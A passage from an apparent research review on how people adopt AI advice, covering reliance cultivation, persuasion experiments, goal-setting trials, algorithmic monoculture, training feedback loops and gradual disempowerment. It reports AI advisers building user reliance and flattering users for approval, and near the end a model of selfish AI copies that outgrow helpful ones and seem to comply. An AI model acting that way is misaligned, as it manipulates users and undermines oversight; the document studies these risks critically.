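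Neither measure reverses what people have already done on the adviser's recommendation. Oberman shows this with a world that has a good state and a bad state, and no way out of the bad one. Suppose the hospital owns a rehabilitation building that it could never buy back, and the adviser recommends selling it every month. With reliance capped at 5%, the building has a 5% chance of being sold each month, and the hospital has less than an 8% chance of still owning it after 50 months. A reset has the same weakness if the adviser can build up some reliance between resets. The cap still limits the expected loss as judged from the first month, because later months count for less. But a manager who takes over in the fifth year will probably find that the building has been sold.

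Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe. A company can easily delete what its model remembers about a user, but reliance also consists of the user's own habits. The manager remembers that the model was right last week, and she may have forgotten how to draw up a roster. Deleting the model's notes would then leave much of her reliance in place, and an adviser whose reward includes later sessions would still earn more reward by encouraging it. Oberman mentions the loss of skills and says that resets don't repair it, but he leaves it out of his calculations. A cap has a similar problem, because the people who enforce it may also rely on the adviser.

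### Which advisers the model describes

The adviser in Oberman's model plans ahead to maximise approval. If reliance brings it no extra approval (α = 0), it never cultivates reliance, however patient it is. The result about cultivation therefore doesn't apply to an adviser that has no rewards and was never selected for approval. The equation for reliance may still apply, because it doesn't depend on why a message has a high η. A model that learned a warm and confident tone from its training texts could raise people's reliance as much as one that chose this tone to gain more approval later.

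The numbers are illustrative, and the conclusions depend heavily on them. If α were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and an adviser with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate, however long the session. Evidence that people prefer agreeable answers doesn't establish that α is above zero, because α measures whether people who rely on an adviser rate the same answer more highly.

The model also simplifies the person. She never draws her own conclusions from the advice, as a manager does who reads "shorter waiting times" and hires receptionists. A person who draws her own conclusions can protect herself, so Oberman's formulas overstate how much guaranteed value she loses. Reliance in the model also grows even when the advice is bad, which Oberman deliberately chose as a worst case. Real people may trust an adviser less after it has embarrassed them.

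In another respect, the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that what the person wants never changes. A manager who reads about queues every Monday may come to care more about queues than about patients' health, and would then feel that the adviser was serving her better than ever. Oberman leaves such changes to future work.

The biggest doubt is whether the adviser would be patient enough. Developers often train models on single replies, which doesn't directly reward a message for approval it earns 16 rounds later. That alone would make Oberman's investment unlikely, but an adviser needs patience only if cultivation loses it approval. If that loss, c, is zero, the threshold γ* is also zero, and the adviser cultivates however little it values the future. In the GPT-4o update and in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, flattering or reassuring replies seem to have gained approval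 immediately. Training on single replies can then build reliance as a by-product, provided that people come to rely on advisers that flatter them. Patience matters for subtler kinds of cultivation. For example, the adviser might give the manager a finished roster without the explanation that would let her write the next one herself, even though she would have rated the reply slightly higher with the explanation.

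Companies can also select for long-term results that the model itself doesn't plan for. Suppose a company tests two versions for a month. Users approve of 90% of the first version's replies and 88% of the second's, but 70% of the first group and 74% of the second are still using the product at the end. If the company keeps the second version, it accepts less approval per reply in exchange for more users later, as Oberman's adviser does. Neither version needs to plan beyond its next sentence, because the company chooses between them using a month of results. According to the New York Times, return rates did influence decisions at OpenAI in 2025, though the reports don't include how long the tests ran or whether returning users had become less able to manage without the product.

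People also return to a product because it is good. The second version might have been faster or better at writing rosters, and keeping it for that reason would have helped users. To find out, the company could test volunteers from both groups with advice that sometimes contains a deliberate mistake, and count how many mistakes each group misses. If the second group misses many more than the first, the company has probably selected for reliance, even if it didn't intend to.

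## How far do people adopt what AI systems tell them?

A test with deliberate mistakes would measure how often people adopt an answer. The hospital manager adopted a goal, which is a much bigger step because her staff then spent a year searching for ways to reach it. Beliefs, such as the view that queues are the hospital's worst problem, and courses of action, such as opening an evening clinic, fall between the two. Researchers know a fair amount about how people adopt answers and beliefs from AI systems, less about actions, and very little about goals.

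### Answers

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees some advice, and may then change their answer. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used this design for four tasks, with 49 to 79 people on each. Participants dated paintings, identified American cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm in online comments, or judged from census data how much somebody earned. The researchers told them the advice was right about 80% of the time. The advice came from averaging earlier participants' answers, not from a real AI model, so the results show how people treat advice, whatever the quality of AI at the time.

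Depending on the task, people adjusted their answers in 35% to 56% of cases, including cases where only their confidence changed. The advice raised accuracy from 64% to 76% on the paintings and from 70% to 74% on the census questions. But anyone who had copied every piece of advice would have been right about 80% of the time, more often than the average participant on any of the four tasks.

People also rely partly on their own judgement when the advice is a number. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager who makes a forecast, sees one or more recommendations, and then makes a final forecast. When participants saw recommendations from both an organisation's AI and a personal AI assistant, their final forecasts gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. In some rounds, participants had to take an extra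 step to consult the personal assistant. Some participants didn't try, and others tried but failed to get its advice. An adviser's influence therefore depends on whether people consult it and how much they trust it.

### Advice fitted to its readers

Once researchers know how people respond to advice, they can adjust the advice to get a better response. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained two small neural networks on their data. One predicted whether a person would change her answer, and the other predicted by how much. The researchers then looked for the way of displaying the adviser's confidence that would, according to these predictions, lead people to the most accurate final answers. The recommended answer stayed the same, but the display gave it a confidence of

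1 / (1 + e^−(αa + β)),

where a is the logarithm of the odds that the adviser's answer is right, by its own honest estimate. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is honest. With α = 1 and β = 1, an honest 60% appears as 80%, and no answer ever appears with less than 73%. In tests with hundreds of people, exaggerated confidence improved their final answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues agreed that such a display can mislead users, and they did not recommend it for practical use.

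This is selection for effects, because the researchers chose the displayed number based on what readers would do after seeing it. They aimed to make the readers themselves more accurate, which makes the exaggeration look harmless. But a company could presumably use the same procedure to find the display that sells the most scheduling software.

Liu and Sinchaisri studied a similar problem mathematically. Suppose the hospital manager expects 90 emergency patients on Friday and her personal AI assistant also forecasts 90, but the hospital's own forecasting system has good evidence for 120. If she gives all three numbers equal weight, an honest forecast of 120 leads her to expect 100. The system would have to announce 180 for her to expect 120. If there is only an even chance that she consults the personal assistant, no single announcement leads her to expect 120 in both cases. The best announcement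 is about 159, which leads her to expect 125 patients if she doesn't consult the assistant and 113 if she does.

In the city manager experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri tested a cruder version of this policy, which assumed that people trust two AI recommendations equally and ignore their own first forecast. Participants' final forecasts were more accurate on average than with unadjusted advice, but still had some error. The calculation also assumes that people never notice the exaggeration. A manager who learned that the system regularly forecasts 180 patients when 120 arrive would soon start to discount its forecasts.

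### Beliefs

The best evidence on beliefs comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared how well AI systems and people change opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chats did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary members of an online panel, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and each debater had been paid for about eight hours of preparation. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to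 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants' suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

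Most of the effect of a single conversation had worn off five to ten months later, when 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to these systems, but their experiments did not measure the effect of regular contact.

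In this contest, the researchers also told each model which side to argue for and which strategy to use. The results show how far an AI can move beliefs when somebody wants them moved, which matters to political campaigns and the people they target. They are weak evidence of what happens when a manager asks an open question of a model that has not been told to persuade her. That model may argue less forcefully, or may not consistently favour one side.

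Experiments with writing assistants come closer to the manager's situation, because their users want help with a text and have not agreed to a debate. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier trials in which assistants with a built-in bias changed both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the attitudes they held afterwards. Its explanation is that people who write without help search their memories for ideas, while people who get suggestions from an opinionated assistant as they type spend their effort judging and developing its ideas instead. The writer chooses among ideas the assistant supplies, much as the manager chooses from her shortlist of eight plans. Because researchers deliberately built the bias into these assistants, the trials are evidence that people adopt a bias they didn't ask for, but the biases of commercial assistants still have to be measured one by one.

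### Courses of action

People can be persuaded without acting on it, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran another experiment in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants gave away real money, though a £1 bonus from a study is easier to part with than one's own savings. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

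Evidence on bigger decisions comes mostly from what people report. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people said they had followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Some of them may have intended to do the same thing anyway, and people who liked a conversation may be quicker to say they acted on it.

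Records of conversations avoid some of these problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, Claude's developer. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read and rate the conversations. They looked for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a decision that depends on her own values. In the worst cases of this last risk, users asked what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent Claude's words unchanged, and came back for the next message, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges.

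Each of the three risks appeared in severe form in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but less than 1% of those on software. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote that "it wasn't me". In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted or acted on false beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that users had acted against their own values.

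These percentages cover only deference that threatens a person's grasp of the facts or her own values, so they are not rates of adoption. They would leave out a manager who asks for a target, thinks it over, agrees and spends a year on it. The figures are probably too low even for the kind of deference they cover, since somebody who regrets following advice has little reason to go back and tell the model. The study does show that some people hand over decisions almost completely, and that they tend to do so in private matters where nobody can look up the right answer.

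Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received more thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on approval could encourage deference. These cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models may have changed, people may have come to trust them more, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

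### A prediction without any advice

People sometimes change what they do because of an AI that has told them nothing. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from philosophy. A participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A contains $1. The researchers tell her that an AI has already predicted her choice, and that Box B contains $3 if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. She doesn't know what it predicted, but she gets $1 more by taking both boxes, whatever Box B contains.

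In the first two experiments, the comparison group heard that a random device had filled Box B. The third experiment used stories that posed a similar choice, such as one about a job interview, and compared AI predictions with a human expert's predictions and with no prediction. The table gives the share of choices in which participants gave up the guaranteed reward.

| Experiment | Random device or no prediction | AI | Human expert |
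|---|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | 26% | 41% | – |
| Second (601 people), without a chat beforehand | 15% | 45% | – |
| Second, with a chat beforehand | 15% | 42% | – |
| Third (303 people) | 11% | 27% | 37% |

In the first two experiments combined, mentioning an AI multiplied participants' odds of leaving the dollar behind by 3.39. No system had predicted anything, but being told that an AI was involved was enough to move many participants in the same direction. This is a clear case of steering without an optimiser in the adviser's place, although the researchers had designed the situation to elicit it.

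Naito and Shirado explain the result by proposing that people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Someone reasoning this way thinks that if she takes only Box B, the AI probably predicted it and the $3 will be there. This reasoning favours taking only Box B if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. On average, participants put its accuracy at only about 62%, and the estimates of those who took one box did not differ clearly from the estimates of those who took both. The explanation may be right for people who put the AI's accuracy above two thirds, but it seems unlikely to account for everyone who took only Box B.

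About 43% of the people in the AI groups took only Box B, and how much this reduced earnings depends on what the AI is assumed to have predicted. If the AI had always predicted that people would take both boxes, those who took only Box B would have got nothing instead of $1, and average earnings would have been 43% lower than if everyone had taken both. If it had always predicted that people would take only Box B, they would have got $3 instead of $4, and average earnings would have been 11% lower. Some of this loss would have occurred without an AI, since a fair number of people left the dollar even when a random device had filled the box.

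In a fourth experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. For half of them, it always predicted that they would take both boxes. More of these people did so as the rounds went on, which made the prediction look more accurate although the AI had not changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But people who kept finding Box B empty had a good reason to take the dollar next time, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the increase. In the last round, 31% still took only Box B, twice the share with a random device in the second experiment, where people chose only once.

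### When people reject advice

Participants in one experiment hardly followed an AI's advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, and the researchers measured how far each choice was from the AI's recommendation before and after participants saw it. Someone who began one point further away than another participant ended 0.925 points further away. This figure would be 0 if everybody had adopted the recommendation and 1 if everybody had ignored it. Adding a rationale made no detectable difference. The experiment used GPT-4o, which was old by 2026, and a newer model might be more convincing. But the best portfolio also depends on how much risk a person is willing to take, and people may feel that they are the best judges of that.

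Such resistance is much older than chatbots. Liu and Sinchaisri review decades of research in which people who received advice moved only part of the way towards it. How far they moved depended on what they already knew, how uncertain they were, how expert the adviser seemed, and how much was at stake. In field studies, managers and workers often depart from computer programs' recommendations. People may rely less on a program after seeing it make a mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, but under some conditions they prefer a program's advice to a person's.

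Whether people adopt advice also depends on the reasons given for it. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people rarely adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with bad justifications. Knowing the subject protects people only a little against AI persuasion. In the contest on British policies, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among the less informed.

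All these defences work best when people can see that something is wrong. The players with the boxes learned after every round whether the AI had been right, and many adapted. Participants in the persuasion contest had no such feedback, and false claims moved them about as much as true ones. Adopting a goal is more like the persuasion contest, because a mistaken goal can go unnoticed for a long time.

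### Goals

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on goals, run in early 2026. In it, 470 American adults wrote a short reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had derived from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word. The model's goals were much better by the usual criteria, such as being specific and having a deadline, scoring 4.7 out of 5 on average against 3.7 for the goals people had written themselves.

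People still cared less about the goals the model wrote for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their sense of ownership at 4.2 and their commitment at 4.5, compared with 6.2 and 6.1 among people who wrote their own goals. Among the 332 participants who reported back two weeks later, 73% of those who had written their own goals had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 47% of those with the model's goals. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their own abilities, and Chi and colleagues point out that these people may also be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

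This counts against the idea that people will simply pursue whatever goal a machine gives them. But the participants had not asked for their goals and could not turn them down. The hospital manager requested a target and judged it before she accepted it, so she would probably feel more attached to hers. Still, nearly half of the people with the model's goals said they had acted on at least two of them. We can't tell how much of this was due to the model, because it had drawn the goals from people's own reflections. Someone who wrote about missing her sister may have received the goal of calling her when she would have called anyway.

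Other trials used AI to help people with their own goals. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial in which employed adults set three goals for the coming month. Beforehand, one group talked to an AI career coach based on Claude Sonnet, another answered written questions on similar topics, and a third had no support. The researchers randomised 517 people and analysed the 323 who passed the attention checks and returned. After two weeks, the coached group rated its progress at 3.45 out of 7, compared with 3.34 for the questionnaire group and 3.02 for the group without support. The coach therefore had a modest advantage over no support and no clear advantage over written questions, though it made people feel more answerable for their progress than the questions did.

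Talking to the coach may also have changed which goals people chose, though the trial wasn't designed to test this. The researchers had asked for career goals, but 70 of the 107 people who talked to the coach set at least one goal unrelated to their careers. An exploratory analysis suggests that the conversation brought up a broader range of goals.

Suggestions from a chatbot do not necessarily help people set better goals. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots in a study of 543 people. Feedback on a goal that someone had already drafted made it more specific, but suggestions tailored to the person had no effect on the main measures of goal quality. None of the chatbots made people more committed or more inclined to act. However, the researchers measured the quality of the goals, not whether the chatbots changed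 what people aimed for. If a chatbot's suggestions had led fifty people to switch from learning Python to running a marathon, these measures would not have detected the change as long as the new goals were just as specific.

None of the three experiments therefore tests whether a model can steer people's goals. To test that, researchers would have to vary what the model suggests. They could give one group a model that favours health goals and another a model that favours work goals, let people accept or refuse the suggestions, and find out a year later how each group had spent its time. Asking people what they did would not be enough, because they may exaggerate their progress on any goal they remember setting.

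It is also uncertain how well results about personal goals carry over to organisations. A person can quietly drop a personal goal that doesn't feel like her own. In a hospital, the manager adopts the target but other people do the work, and they pursue it because their heads of department check the figures. These staff seldom write their targets anyway, so a lack of ownership may weaken a machine-written goal less in a hospital than in private life. The manager's own lack of ownership could even be useful, since she may find it easier to abandon a target midyear if it never felt like her idea.

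## What changes when many people adopt the same outputs?

A manager who drops a bad target midyear reduces the damage at her own hospital. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each choose a target in their own way, with an independent 5% chance of picking a faulty one. About 50 will pick a faulty target, almost always between 30 and 70, and the chance that more than 100 do is less than one in a billion. Now suppose all 1,000 follow one adviser, who has the same 5% chance of picking a faulty target. The expected number is still 50, but the actual number is 1,000 if the adviser's target is faulty and zero if it isn't.

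If each faulty target harms only that hospital's own patients, the expected harm is the same in both cases. But a patient whom one hospital sends home too early can go to another that still has room. If total harm grows with the square of the number of faulty hospitals, sharing an adviser makes the expected harm about 20 times as large. A shared fault may also be harder to notice. If patients keep coming back at 50 hospitals, those hospitals look bad beside the 950 others, but if patients come back everywhere, people may think this is normal. Once somebody notices, though, the company can correct its model once instead of waiting for 50 hospitals to find their own mistakes.

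Having several advisers helps if their faults are independent. With ten advisers and 100 hospitals each, the chance that all 1,000 hospitals are wrong together is about one in ten trillion. If the ten companies trained their models on much the same texts, that chance could be close to 5% again.

### A more accurate adviser can leave a group worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared adviser can do harm even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available.

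Suppose two hospitals each need a surgeon, and there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally mediocre. Each hospital's own evaluator ranks the excellent surgeon first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The table gives a hospital's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
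|---|---|---|
| Hospital uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Hospital uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A hospital improves its chances of finding the excellent surgeon by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both keep their own evaluators, because the second hospital is less likely to correct the first one's mistake. When the algorithm fails to rank the excellent surgeon first, a second hospital using the same list finds her only half the time, while one with its own evaluator finds her 70% of the time.

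Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, two firms can rationally adopt the same algorithm and be jointly worse off than if they had used human evaluators, even though the algorithm is more accurate. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, some algorithm has this effect however accurate the human evaluators are, although a sufficiently accurate algorithm still makes both firms better off. Some common models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions. The Plackett-Luce model never satisfies the first, and under it sharing a ranking makes no difference.

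The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms together did about 4% worse. In another with three firms, each got 0.551 instead of 0.552. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg) proved that when firms choose their advice selfishly, together they still get at least half of what the best combination of advisers would give them. The proof assumes that hiring any candidate is at least as good as hiring nobody, and roughly that every adviser is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. If advisers share a strong enough bias, the second assumption fails and the losses can be much larger.

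The effect depends on whether the adopters are competing for the same thing. Two hospitals can both adopt the same target, but they cannot both hire the same surgeon. Even when hospitals aren't competing, they learn from each other's results, so if 1,000 of them try the same plan, nobody finds out whether another would have worked better.

Shared advice can also serve its users at the expense of others. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) reports a market experiment in which participants who received advice designed for collusion ended up producing less and earning more than participants without advice. The advised participants had made no explicit agreement. When competing producers hold back supply, their customers usually pay higher prices.

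### How alike are the models' answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured similarity on a scale where texts with the same content score close to 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

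*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison exaggerates the effect, because two answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ. In the original data, pairs of answers with different ideas typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. At least 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains.

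Neither paper includes a reliable sample of human answers, which we need to measure the models' influence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers mentioned a river. If 80% of people would have thought of a river anyway, the models hardly change what people write, but if only 30% would have, the models could lead half of all writers to use a river metaphor they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

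*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) comes closer to the hospital manager's question. They had seven models choose one strategy from each of seven pairs of business strategies. On most pairs the models favoured the same option, such as long-term over short-term performance, or helping workers over replacing them. In more than 15,000 further trials with ChatGPT, describing the organisation, which in some trials was in healthcare, changed the share of favoured answers by only 11% on average. Reversing the order of the options made the favoured answer 19% less likely on five of the seven pairs.

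This is good evidence that models favour particular strategies when somebody asks them for one. It is weaker evidence that the advice is bad, because long-term thinking may be right for most organisations. The researchers also forced the models to choose between two strategies, and ChatGPT often recommended both when allowed to. The study did not measure whether any manager followed the advice.

### Do people's own work and ideas become alike?

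Several experiments suggest that people's work becomes more alike when they use a model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises three of them. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found less variety among essays that people wrote with a model, and Anderson and colleagues found the same for brainstorming. The pattern may extend to science. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI have three to five times the output and citations, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

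However, similar wording does not necessarily mean similar ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) distinguished between the two in 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the website Kaggle since 2019. Many of these programs contain a seed, a number that fixes their random choices so that others can repeat the run. Programmers usually regard the choice of seed as unimportant, but 42 has long been popular because of a joke in a comic novel. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42% of the programs with a seed used 42. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have reached about 56% by May 2026, but it reached 91.9%.

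The programs also became more alike in their wording, such as variable names and data-loading commands, but Burtch found no such trend in their approach to the problem. His explanation is that programmers tell the assistant which method to use but leave the details to it, so only the details converge. Approaches may converge somewhat too, since they were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written comments. If he is right, the hospitals are at risk of converging on the same targets, because a manager who asks a model which target to pursue is delegating the kind of choice that most contestants made themselves.

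Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier study by Liu in which conservatives' Reddit comments seemed to become more alike after late 2022. They found that a common measure of similarity depended strongly on the length of the texts. When they replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The difference disappeared when they controlled properly for length. A rise in similarity across a website since ChatGPT's release may therefore mean only that people have started to write longer or shorter comments.

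### When adopted answers become training data

A company that trains its next model on recent texts will include texts that the last model influenced. Recommender systems had the same problem before chatbots did. In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated recommender systems that learned from users who had already seen recommendations. The users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off.

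When a model learns from choices it has influenced, copying those choices doesn't by itself strengthen the majority preference. Suppose half of all hospitals decide for themselves whether to target waiting times or infections, and 60% of those choose waiting times. The other half follow a model, and each year's model learns from the targets that all hospitals chose the year before. If the model recommends each target exactly as often as hospitals chose it, the overall share choosing waiting times stays at 60%.

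But training can turn a mild preference into a strong one, as training on approval does. Suppose it squares the odds. A model trained on texts that favour waiting times by 60 to 40 then names them 69% of the time, which raises the share of all hospitals choosing them from 60% to 65%. Each later model learns from the higher share that the previous one produced, until 75% of hospitals choose waiting times and the model names them 90% of the time. This repeated training adds ten percentage points to the five added by the first model.

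When more hospitals rely on the model, the starting point can matter more than what people prefer. Suppose 80% of hospitals follow the model, and only 40% of the others would choose waiting times. The share choosing waiting times settles at 86% if it starts above about 53%, and at 9% if it starts lower. The outcome could depend on the texts the first model learned from.

There is evidence for one part of this loop. *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites research by Shumailov and colleagues on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI-generated data gradually lose the variety of the original data. In the calculation, the hospitals that decide for themselves prevent a complete collapse, and companies can similarly keep adding texts that people wrote without AI help to the training data. Removing AI-generated text would not break the loop, though. If a manager adopts a model's target,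 opens evening clinics and describes them in her own words, her report still passes on the model's lean, even though a person wrote it about a real hospital. None of the studies above follows a target from a model's answer to an organisation's choice to the next model, so the strength of the real loop is unknown.

### Could whole societies drift away from what people want?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever seeks power. At present, all three serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending amounts to about 70% of national income, so most companies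 must make things that people want.

If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears and the first becomes weaker. Workers cannot usefully strike if machines can replace them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that insists on having humans make its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and the winners can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

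The argument probably overstates how much people's influence depends on their work. Rich countries spend large sums on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote and have families who care about them. People could also own the machines or receive a share of the profits through taxes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might then stay rich, but object that most of the economy could end up serving purposes unrelated to people. How bad that is depends on whether people would lose anything they need, or only their share of a much larger economy.

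It is also unclear why people would let this happen, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. Competition is part of the answer. The two hospitals in the hiring example could both know that the shared algorithm harms them and still adopt it, because a hospital that gives it up alone does even worse. People often solve such problems with laws, and a law could require every hospital to keep its own evaluators. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether such laws would survive pressure from those who profit from breaking them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this pressure could arise, but their account doesn't show that it would defeat the laws, let alone permanently.

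### Is the drift optimisation?

Some drift favours no target. Suppose every hospital follows a model that recommends each target with a probability equal to the share of hospitals that chose it the year before. The shares will then wander by chance until one target takes over. If someone persuades fifty hospitals to switch before then, nothing in the process tends to reverse the change.

In the loop that squares the odds, by contrast, the share settles at 75% from any starting point when half of all hospitals follow the model. If a campaign lowers the share to 65%, it climbs back to 75%. The hospitals and the model together are therefore an optimising system in Flint's sense, because the whole tends towards one state and recovers from disturbances. No part of the system searches for a share of 75%, and the share would settle there even if nobody wanted it to.

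The drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear would involve many optimisers, since companies constantly look for ways to raise their profits. Human influence would shrink because the companies' targets leave it out, much as follow-up care shrank in the hospital that pursued short queues. We could test whether the economy as a whole tends to reduce human influence by watching how it responds to a disturbance. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every loan. If the approvals have become a formality after ten years, the system has recovered from the disturbance. If people are still turning down loans that the machine recommended, the tendency was weak or absent.

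### What competition between models adds

Competition can select advice for its effects even if no company intends it to. Suppose two advisers start with equal numbers of customers, and the second grows 5% faster than the first in each round of contracts. After 20 rounds it has 73% of the market, and after 60 it has 95%. If it grows faster because of the effects of its advice, the market has selected for those effects. Which effects the market selects for depends on what customers can see. If hospitals renew a contract when their queues get shorter, the market favours advisers that shorten queues, and it favours advisers that keep patients healthy only if hospitals also measure health and act on the results.

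In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection of this kind would favour AI systems that benefit people. They consider lineages, meaning successive copies and versions of a model, and do not assume that these systems intend anything. Serving people takes resources that a lineage could have used to multiply, so selection works against serving them if everybody benefits, including people who support rival lineages. But copies of a model share weights and computers, so they can all fail at once, and people may then restore mainly the copies that served them.

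For example, suppose helpful copies, which serve people, multiply by 1.5 in a normal round, and selfish copies, which serve only themselves, multiply by 2. In one round out of ten, there is a shared failure, after which people restore all the helpful copies and none of the selfish ones. A lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 40% helpful copies. If the selfish copies can restore even a third of their number without human help, the best share of helpful copies falls to zero.

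Lo and Zhao's model is a theory that no measurements support, and companies still decide which AI models to copy. In the theory, machines' dependence on people protects people only to the extent that they can tell which systems have served them and direct their support accordingly. If their tests are poor, strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. Good tests also take effort, while everybody benefits from them. A hospital that spends a year checking whether its adviser's targets made patients healthier pays for the whole study, and the other 999 hospitals can wait for the result.
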